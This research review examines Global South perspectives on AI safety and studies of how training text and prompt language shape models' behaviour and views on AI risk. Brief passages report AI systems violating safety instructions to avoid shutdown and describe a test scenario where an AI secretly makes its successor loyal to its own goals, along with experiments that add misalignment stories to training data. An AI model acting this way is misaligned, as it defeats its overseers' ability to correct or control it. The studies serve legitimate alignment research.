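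A much smaller group works on catastrophic risk. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members, who study how to monitor models' reasoning and test whether models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. It runs in-person courses with BlueDot, a British training organisation, but classroom teaching produces little text for web crawlers to collect. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of adversarial prompts in English and Portuguese. They found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets.

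Foreign funders pay for much of this work. According to the forum post, one American funder, Open Philanthropy, has given an estimated $800,000 to build safety expertise in Latin America, and local institutions are wary of appearing to be part of an outside agenda. The post's author used Claude for brainstorming and editing and estimates that more than 10% of the text is AI-generated, so a model trained on the post would learn about Latin American safety work partly from another model's writing.

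### Africa, India and Southeast Asia

Much African writing distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) defines model risks as risks from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons. Deployment risks depend on where people use the system. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse, and automated welfare decisions without an appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms in a country with weak courts and regulators. Orembo also calls the frontier concerns legitimate.

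Her employer, the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa, takes a similar position in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), which names targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections as immediate harms that global discussions neglect. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's *About the Hub* stresses synthetic content and disinformation that harm women and girls. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the hub in September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). *Priorities for Africa*, from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, lists dependence on foreign technology, harmful data extraction and exploitative work.

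Other African researchers concentrate on disasters. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) was written mostly by researchers at African institutions, including the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers. It defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. The harm must also be sudden and of a kind that would not have happened without frontier AI. The researchers worry about how a failure would spread. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, so a clinic could have few of the backups against an AI error that are assumed when systems are tested in rich countries.

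Indian organisations put more weight on language. In February 2026 Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI with partners including ITS Rio in Brazil. At the launch, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), an Indian official pointed out that developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said a medical chatbot could miss an emergency because the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water" in some local languages. The network plans multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, and studies of AI's effects on jobs and healthcare.

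Jam Kraprayoon said at the Brookings webinar that Southeast Asian governments have not settled on what AI safety means. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon call for more public involvement and local research. Kraprayoon worries most about cybercrime. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people, and AI could let them clone voices and automate phishing. The policymakers he spoke with, though, were most anxious about missing the AI boom.

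All these African, Indian and Southeast Asian texts are in English. Counts by language therefore fail in both directions:

| Text | Language | Error in a count by language |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 24 official languages | Counts one viewpoint up to 24 times |
| Latin American bills based on the Act | Spanish and Portuguese | Counts a largely European framing as local |
| Costa Rican bill written by ChatGPT | Spanish | Counts an American chatbot's text as Costa Rican |
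| Orembo's essay | English | Hides an African view |
| Digital Watch's record of the network launch | English | Hides Indian, African and Brazilian views |

Website language labels can be misleading. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, AI4D's summary of the paper by Segun and colleagues, is in the French section of AI4D's website but is written in English.

### Whether the prevailing definition is Western

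Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series led by Chinasa Okolo that began in February 2025, aims to counter what it calls Western-centric assumptions. Okolo and Raji (2026) use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation.

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, accepts that AI safety traditionally covers both biased algorithms and threats to human survival, but objects to the balance between them. She argues that the dominant discussion serves technology institutions and rich countries, and favours abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised people already suffer. She cites the narrow range of countries at the early AI summits, and popular tests such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, which reward knowledge of American law, politics and culture. She argues that this is unfair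 and also makes AI less reliable, because developers don't learn how their systems behave in most of the world.

The evidence about the summits is stronger than the evidence about the tests. The summits set international priorities, so it matters who attended. The tests mostly measure knowledge, as would the West African, Brazilian and Thai exams that Okolo proposes adding, so a model could do well on all of them and still be dangerous.

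At the webinar, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a contributor of Māori descent, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" that pursues undefined futures while data centres use up water and power in the Pacific. He wants AI safety to mean controlling present damage.

The obvious reply is that a claim's birthplace has no bearing on whether it is true. If an AI system can escape human control, people in Nairobi are in danger whether or not someone in Berkeley said so first. Ireri and colleagues give a detailed version of this reply, and Okolo is one of them. They looked for a specifically African form of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, by examining three possible sources:

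- Training methods are the same everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit a badly chosen measure of success will do so in Lagos or London.
- Developers in Africa use the same model architectures as everyone else, with the same built-in tendencies.
- African data does differ, but they regard it as part of one general human distribution. Unfamiliar conditions can expose a hidden flaw without creating a new kind of flaw.

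They conclude that the mechanisms are universal but that African conditions may trigger them in ways that conditions elsewhere do not. The argument is theoretical and does not address how likely a loss of control is. Laboratory evidence matters more for that question. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Critics who call such results Western still need to address them on their merits.

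The evidence about AI risks depends on where people look for it. Orembo describes how AI safety institutes, few of them in the Global South, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies. She also reports a remark by Costa Rica's science minister that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about its risks. If nobody tests a medical chatbot in Chichewa, its failures in that language will be missing from the evidence used to assess AI risks.

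Definitions can hide harms too. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues work out what a loss of $200 billion would mean for two countries:

| | Kenya | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | About $130 billion | About $3.6 trillion |
| $200 billion as a share of GDP | About 150% | About 6% |
| Loss that meets a threshold of 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |

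An AI failure could wipe out Kenya's entire annual output and still fall short of the companies' threshold for economic damage. The companies also count deaths, so a disaster on that scale might qualify on that basis. The 5% figure is a judgement call and misses some serious events, such as the 2022 ransomware attack that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost of that attack at 2.4% of GDP.

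Okolo's criticism of who sets thresholds and designs tests therefore holds up well, but the stronger claim that concern about losing control of AI is a Western preoccupation does not. Chinese scientists and officials share that concern, Orembo accepts it, and Abungu's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* urges governments in the Global South to take it seriously. "Western" is an imprecise name for the problem. Okolo notes that AI also disproportionately harms Black, Indigenous and disabled people in rich countries, and the Carnegie Endowment traces many such harms to inequality and lack of power wherever they occur.

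The reply cannot settle which harms should take priority. Orembo describes slow exclusion from credit, welfare or medical care as an existential matter for people with no means of redress. Ireri and colleagues would not count 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a severe AI risk, because societies have more time to respond to slow harms. Both positions come from African institutions. Choosing between them depends on how one weighs likely, gradual harm against sudden disaster, and more data on AI systems would only partly help.

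The two concerns overlap in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI makes their participation unnecessary. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* compares this to the region's long experience of economic dependency and of losing the power to make its own decisions. A model could reasonably classify such a text as being about either loss of control or dependence on foreign systems.

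### A multinational report as a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a partial test of whether the focus on loss of control comes from a narrow group of countries. If it does, a report with contributors from many countries should have a different focus. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The United States isn't on the published list.

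The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full control of the content. The chair is Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Of the 33 writers listed below him, one works at Concordia AI in Beijing, and none lists an employer in Africa, Latin America, India or Southeast Asia, though an employer is weak evidence of where someone comes from. Only three list a Bay Area university. The writers are therefore mostly based in North America and Europe, which fits Okolo's complaint about Western dominance better than a complaint about the Bay Area.

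The report's section on loss of control is slightly longer than any of its seven other sections on particular risks, at about eight of roughly 51 pages. Cyberattacks, manipulation, biological and chemical risks, and threats to human autonomy get about seven pages each, and labour markets get five. Bengio and colleagues dropped several subjects covered in the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Several of these are central to African and Latin American writing.

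The 2025 edition had a similarly broad panel, so national participation can't explain the change. Bengio and colleagues say that, after consultation, they narrowed the scope to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement a separate UN panel. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, strong institutions, and fair access to computing power and data. None of these is among the eight risks, which shows that a contributor's emphasis can have little effect on the chapters.

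The UN panel gave its members more control, and its 40 experts wrote the preliminary report themselves. Eight of them are listed under African countries and two under the United States. The report discusses child sexual abuse material, chatbots linked to users' deaths, unequal access to computing power, and the loss of languages and cultures. It warns that training on consolidated datasets may produce systems that reflect dominant languages and perspectives and marginalise others. It also says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking.

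The comparison suggests that wider authorship adds harms to the list without removing loss of control. The evidence is weak because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members advised on the international report, and the two bodies deliberately divided the subject between them. The mandates governments gave the two bodies probably shaped what they covered at least as much as their experts' nationalities did.

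## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

Counts of safety writing are relevant to a chatbot's answers only if training on such text changes the model. Tice and colleagues tested this directly in their 6.9-billion-parameter models by varying the training text about AI and measuring how often each model chose to misbehave when acting as an AI. A small share of the text made a large difference, but the study used only English and did not ask the models which AI risks matter most. Studies of state media, learning across languages and models' internal workings address part of what it left out.

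### Removing and adding text about AI

The 500 billion tokens of pretraining text came from DCLM, the English-only corpus. One version of the model trained on the unfiltered pretraining and midtraining text. For a second version, a blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data as being about AI, and repeats of other documents replaced what it flagged. Two more versions trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of tokens. These documents showed AIs misbehaving for one version and behaving well for the other.

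Language models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each describes an AI in a high-stakes situation, the action it takes and why it rejects the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from blog posts, podcasts and other articles on AI safety, and the synthetic documents cover the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and no synthetic documents cover those scenarios. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for models that had been through assistant training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless during the test.

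| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after assistant training | Textbook questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment stories added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment stories added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Alignment stories added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
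| Alignment stories added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The benefit extended to the textbook questions and persisted after assistant training. The models in the "at the end" rows were trained on an extra billion tokens after midtraining. The 500 million of these that were synthetic made up less than 0.1% of all the models' training text.

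Training on text about bad AI does not always make a model behave worse. Misalignment stories spread throughout training made no difference on the textbook questions. After assistant training, the model trained on these stories misbehaved less than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for assistant training to target. The same model also became more aligned early in midtraining, while still training on misalignment stories, and they have no clear explanation for this.

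The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is harder to interpret than the effect of the added stories. Guessing would give 50% on these questions, and so would always picking the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which could account for part of its 45%. The blocklist also removed far more than safety writing, including general discussion of AI and passages about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Position bias can't explain 74% or 1%, so the evidence from the added stories is stronger. But each model was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

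The experiment supports one version of the influence claim, that a small share of text about AI can change how a model acts as an AI. It doesn't show whether such text changes a model's default framings, since a model could choose the aligned action every time and still name either loss of control or exploited data labellers as the main danger from AI. The alignment stories might even strengthen a Bay Area framing, because they focus on deception and power-seeking, but nobody has checked. The test also leans toward that framing, since its sources include "AI 2027" and Anthropic's blog.

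### How far the effect spreads

The added text had the most influence on questions that resembled it. Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes scenarios did. On a standard personality test, the models' scores for traits such as openness and extraversion barely differed.

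OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of text on a model similar to its o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training.

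The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but with smaller gaps. The two models trained with extra documents scored about the same on most of the chat tests. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misalignment stories did better than the one trained on alignment stories. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the models worked as agents. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in the story behaves.

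These results are evidence against a strong, general effect, though 340 million tokens may have been too few. They are weaker evidence against an effect on how a model frames AI risk. Safety essays discuss questions much like "What is the greatest danger from AI?", so they may influence a model's answer to that question more than its conduct in a coding task.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 synthetic documents favourable to animal welfare, a value that developers rarely try to instil. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The first model had an advantage because its documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens, while the questions and answers supplied about 0.2 million.

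The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions routinely consider, without instructing the model to care about animals. Appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. A model could acquire a default framing of AI risk in much the same way, from many texts that take one set of dangers for granted. But the documents' advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The effects that Tice and colleagues found lasted much longer, and they added over a thousand times as much text, so the amount of text may determine whether a view survives assistant training.

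### State media and the language of the prompt

Waight and colleagues studied language more directly by measuring how Chinese text changed a model's descriptions of China. They first looked for state-coordinated writing in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or curated, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this writing reached the corpus through copies on other sites.

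The researchers then continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies received up to 64,000 examples from one of three sources:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web text without state-coordinated passages.

Every copy then had the same short assistant training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the assistant training. For the copy trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most about 3.3 million tokens), GPT-4o rated the answers in Chinese as more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sources had weaker effects in the same direction.

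Training on scripted news could reverse the model's answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The change varied strongly by language. It was largest in simplified Chinese, the language of the added text, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages fall in the same order when ranked by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. Translating the assistant training into Chinese reduced the effect on Chinese answers. Waight and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a matching correlation for GPT-5.5 across 38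 countries.

This is the best available evidence that a modest amount of text with a consistent viewpoint can make a model's default view depend on the language it is using. It may overstate the effect in commercial models, because the new text came near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. Scripted news also repeats phrases, which makes it easier for a model to learn. Swahili essays about data labelling come from independent writers and would be less uniform, so the same number might have less effect.

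Adding text in a small language can also add government propaganda or other state-media content. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media accounts for as much as 17.8% of web-crawl data in Uyghur. English crawls also contain foreign state media. Among the state-media pages in English crawls, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

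### Facts stay put, opinions travel

A Swahili essay would matter less to English-speaking users if the model could recall its contents only in Swahili. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this problem with 2,048 invented facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed documents stating these facts into the training text of new bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted this equation to the models' test scores:

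accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + ε

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B. β_A and β_B are the gains in accuracy from each appearance, α is the accuracy without any, and ε is the error. The transfer score compares the two gains:

transfer from B to A = 100 × β_B ÷ β_A

A score of 100% would mean that reading a fact in language B helps a model answer in language A as much as reading it in A. Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. At 0.9%, a thousand documents in one language help a model answer in the other about as much as nine documents in that other language. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%, so size helped, but the score was still low.

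Gaber and colleagues traced much of the failure to languages having separate tokens. To simulate two languages, they made two copies of the same English text with separate token numbers. Transfer between the copies was about zero, even though grammar, culture and data quality were the same. When matching tokens shared half their internal representation, transfer rose to 82.7%. Replacing Arabic words with English equivalents from a dictionary before training raised the English–Arabic score to 12.6%.

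Other work finds more transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued a model's training in Persian after removing Persian text about the things it would be tested on. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, above a floor of 26.0% but still low. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that much transfer happens early in pretraining, especially between languages that share a script. For example, results in Ukrainian closely followed those in Russian.

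Opinions seem to transfer more easily between languages, at least Western European ones. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The six models with sufficiently stable answers showed little difference between languages. The researchers then trained two small models to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using statements from English-language party manifestos. This training shifted the models' opinions by almost the same amount in all five languages.

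Evidence of this from outside Europe is weaker. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) extracted internal directions associated with social values from a model as it processed Chinese text. Pushing the model along these directions also changed its answers in five other languages, which suggests that its representations of values are partly shared across languages.

The difference between the results for facts and opinions may come from the methods. Gaber and colleagues introduced new facts during pretraining, while Weeber and colleagues adjusted finished models that could already distinguish the political left from the right in every language tested. Waight and colleagues added viewpoints through further pretraining, and these only partly carried over to languages other than that of the added text.

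A framing of AI risk combines facts with judgements, so parts of it might carry over between languages while others don't. A model might learn from Swahili text what happened to particular workers in Nairobi but fail to mention it in English. Assistant training in English could also make the model favour discussing loss of control in many other languages. If both happened, English would have more influence than its share of the corpus suggests. No experiment has tested whether both effects occur with AI risk.

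### English inside the model

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations, offers one reason English might have this extra influence. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Llama 2 and found that, partway through a task in another language, the model was usually closer to producing the English word than the correct one.

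In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same pattern in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. They also steered models' output by altering the models' internal activity. This worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions from the language the model was using, so the English-like stage appears to affect the answer.

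The language a model uses internally depends on its training data, so developers can change it through the mix of languages they train on. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that LLM-jp, which was trained on much more Japanese, worked mainly in Japanese. Other models adapted to Japanese used a mixture of Japanese and English.

Wendler and colleagues interpret the internal language as a set of concepts biased towards English rather than as English itself. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and a model might process it through a representation closer to one of the two, losing some of the ambiguity. But a model with English-like representations does not necessarily express Californian opinions. Waight and colleagues' model came to express the Chinese government's views despite its English-centred design.

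### The missing experiment

A direct test would train otherwise identical multilingual models and vary both the language and the framing of the safety writing in their training data. Existing studies vary one or the other. Researchers would start with a corpus with almost all safety writing removed, then add documents with one of three framings (loss of control, labour and surveillance, or information security and social stability) in English, Chinese or Swahili. This would produce nine models, plus a tenth with nothing added.

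The three language versions of each document would be translations of one another, so that only the language differed. Speakers of each language would need to check them, and a smaller trial with untranslated writing could show whether translation changes the result. The models should receive equal numbers of documents rather than equal numbers of tokens, because the same essay can take more tokens in Swahili.

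Training another four models would test the corpus as it is. One would be trained on all its safety writing, and each of the others on everything except the English, Chinese or Swahili safety writing. Removing the English writing would show how much a default depends on it, but would remove the Nairobi letter as well as essays from San Francisco.

Researchers would question all 14 models in all three languages, before and after the same assistant training. Open questions, such as what the greatest danger from AI is, would reveal the default. Direct questions about each framing would show whether a model knows a view that it does not volunteer. Readers who did not know which model wrote an answer would record its problem, cause, judgement and remedy, and whether it acknowledged other views. Different outcomes would point to different remedies:

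| Outcome | Likely explanation | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili documents change only Swahili answers | Defaults stay within a language | Each language needs its own safety writing |
| Documents change answers in every language | Framings transfer | Writing in any language could help |
| A model explains a framing when asked but never offers it | It has the knowledge but a different default | More text alone may not be enough |
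| Differences disappear after assistant training | Assistant training sets the default | Developers should look there first |

Experiments also need to vary the amount of added text. Tice and colleagues used about 1%, while real safety writing is probably a much smaller share of most corpora. Testing 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would show whether realistic amounts have an effect. With results for several amounts, researchers could also adapt Gaber and colleagues' equation by replacing accuracy with the share of answers that lead with a given framing. This would estimate how many Swahili documents have the same effect on English answers as one English document.

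Tice and colleagues estimated that each of their models cost about $35,000. At that price, training 14 models would cost $490,000, and training each one three times to measure chance variation would cost about $1.5 million. A cheaper version would train one model without safety writing, then train copies of it on a final billion tokens that include the documents. Late additions had unusually large effects in Tice and colleagues' base models, so a few full training runs would still be needed to check the results.

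## Tests of deployed models for a default framing

Audits of deployed chatbots can test whether a model has one default framing of AI risk or several. Under the single-default hypothesis, a model leads with the same dangers in every language, so someone who asks in Swahili in Nairobi gets the same framing as someone who asks in English in San Francisco. Under the language-conditioned hypothesis, the framing changes with the language of the prompt.

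### One question to 241 models

A November 2026 audit seems at first to support a single default. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared directly with those of 1,321 people.

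Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence interval, a short explanation, and the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk queried every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, for about $35 in total.

| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
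| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's figure is an average of five answers, which makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, which is still a quarter of the standard deviation among the researchers.

The models' answers also agreed on the cause. Loss of control was the cause given in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and organisational failures or malicious use in almost none.

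Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates of extinction risk than US ones. The difference is roughly that between 10% and 12%, and the evidence for it is weak, because a joint test of all developer regions was not quite significant (P = 0.069). Still, the result counts against the idea that Chinese models play down the risk when people ask in English. Estimates differed more clearly by price, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end.

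Newer models agree more closely with one another than older ones do. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published estimates, or similar alignment methods. About 18% of the explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people.

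That warning is similar to the universality claim, but all 241 models could give users a risk estimate near 10% along with a statement that experts disagree. The explanations are public, so other researchers could count how many include such a statement.

### How the question shapes the answer

Kauk used a single English prompt, and both hypotheses predict similar answers when everyone asks in English. The study therefore can't decide between them.

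The prompt also supplies most of a framing in Entman's sense. It names the problem, describes it as permanent and severe, and offers four causes. A model that would have started with the treatment of data labellers cannot do so. Surveillance appears in the list only as an example of malicious use, and job automation only as a result of competitive pressure, so both count only as routes to catastrophe. Disempowerment, one of the two outcomes in the question, is close to the definition of loss of control, which probably makes loss of control the most natural choice.

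The 88% figure also depends on assuming that the catastrophe has happened. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, rated loss of control as very severe but ranked it below data leaks because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official who agreed with that ranking could still pick loss of control from Kauk's list, and so could a model that would normally start with job losses or fraud.

Models' answers show views on AI even without such prompting. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for open-ended advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI featured prominently in most lists and usually came first when it appeared. Changing a job title to an AI-related one, with every other detail the same, raised the predicted salary by about 10%. The experiments did not cover risk, but they suggest that what a model writes about AI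 unprompted could be much more positive than its answer to a question about extinction.

### Values that barely change with language

Surveys of moral and political values offer better evidence for a single default, because researchers have asked the questions in more than one language. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires in English and Chinese. One covered moral intuitions, and the other asked whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. All 20 models answered more like American respondents than like Chinese ones, although the Chinese government directs the country's developers to follow "socialist core values".

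The team measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. On the questionnaire about justified acts, the models scored 0.30 higher on similarity to Americans than on similarity to Chinese respondents. Matching the prompt's language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only 0.042. Telling the model that it shared their nationality raised similarity by 0.038.

Haslett and colleagues suspect several causes: English training text, Chinese developers' use of output from American models, and assistant training that stresses harmlessness. Harmlessness is closely related to care for others, the only one of six moral dimensions that pulled the models towards American answers. If assistant training is responsible, a more balanced corpus might not remove the models' lean towards American answers.

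*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also compares US and Chinese models. Like the earlier comparison, it finds that changing the prompt language generally makes no significant difference, but it also finds that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, which the earlier comparison did not. A Chinese model might therefore have its own default and keep it in every language, and an audit of AI risk has to allow for this third possibility.

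Results can also look uniform because researchers tested too few languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of models' values in five languages, found mostly secular and individualist answers in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Weeber and colleagues tested only Western European languages, but still found answers significantly more favourable to environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

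Weeber and colleagues also explain why identical answers across languages don't prove that a model has one default. The model could have a separate opinion in each language that agrees with the others by chance or because of later training. So they trained models on English opinions and checked whether the models' opinions in other languages changed too.

A model's single default framing need not be American on every subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models produced when prompts named no culture with those they produced for specific countries. For time and death, the metaphors from prompts that named no culture were closer to the American ones than to those for some other countries. For success, they were sometimes closer to another country's metaphors than to the American ones.

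### Questions about laws and countries

Prompt language matters far more when the answer depends on a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, pensions and freedom of expression, without naming a country. They tested each prompt in English and Chinese under three settings: no instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator coded all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules each answer assumed. A second coder checked 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%.

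When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. The direction was the same for all seven models. The table omits the "helpful" setting, whose results were similar to those with no instruction.

| Instruction | Developers | Prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
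|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| One answer | US | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer | US | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
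| One answer | Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

The forced answers overstate how often models treat American rules as the norm. With no instruction, only about 24% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and most of the rest compared countries or stayed general. About 51% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules, also with no instruction.

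Some of this may be sensible guessing, because most people who write in Chinese live in China. But the guess is wrong for a Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance.

A general answer about AI risk deserves more suspicion than a general answer about tax, because readers can easily see that tax advice is incomplete if it doesn't specify a country. An answer that calls loss of control the main danger may present one community's priority as universal, which is harder to notice.

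Opinions shift too when the subject is a dispute between countries. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, tested models on seven issues between the United States and China, including Taiwan, trade and semiconductors. They scored answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). Some models tend to agree with any statement, so the team put each one in two versions. One version held that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other held the reverse. Two measures then separate opinion from agreeableness:

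net bias = (a + r) ÷ 2

swing = |a − r| ÷ 2

Here *a* is the score for the original statement and *r* is the score for the reversed one, with signs adjusted so that positive always means pro-US. A model that strongly agrees with both versions scores +2 and −2, which gives a net bias of 0 and a swing of 2. It has therefore shown no opinion.

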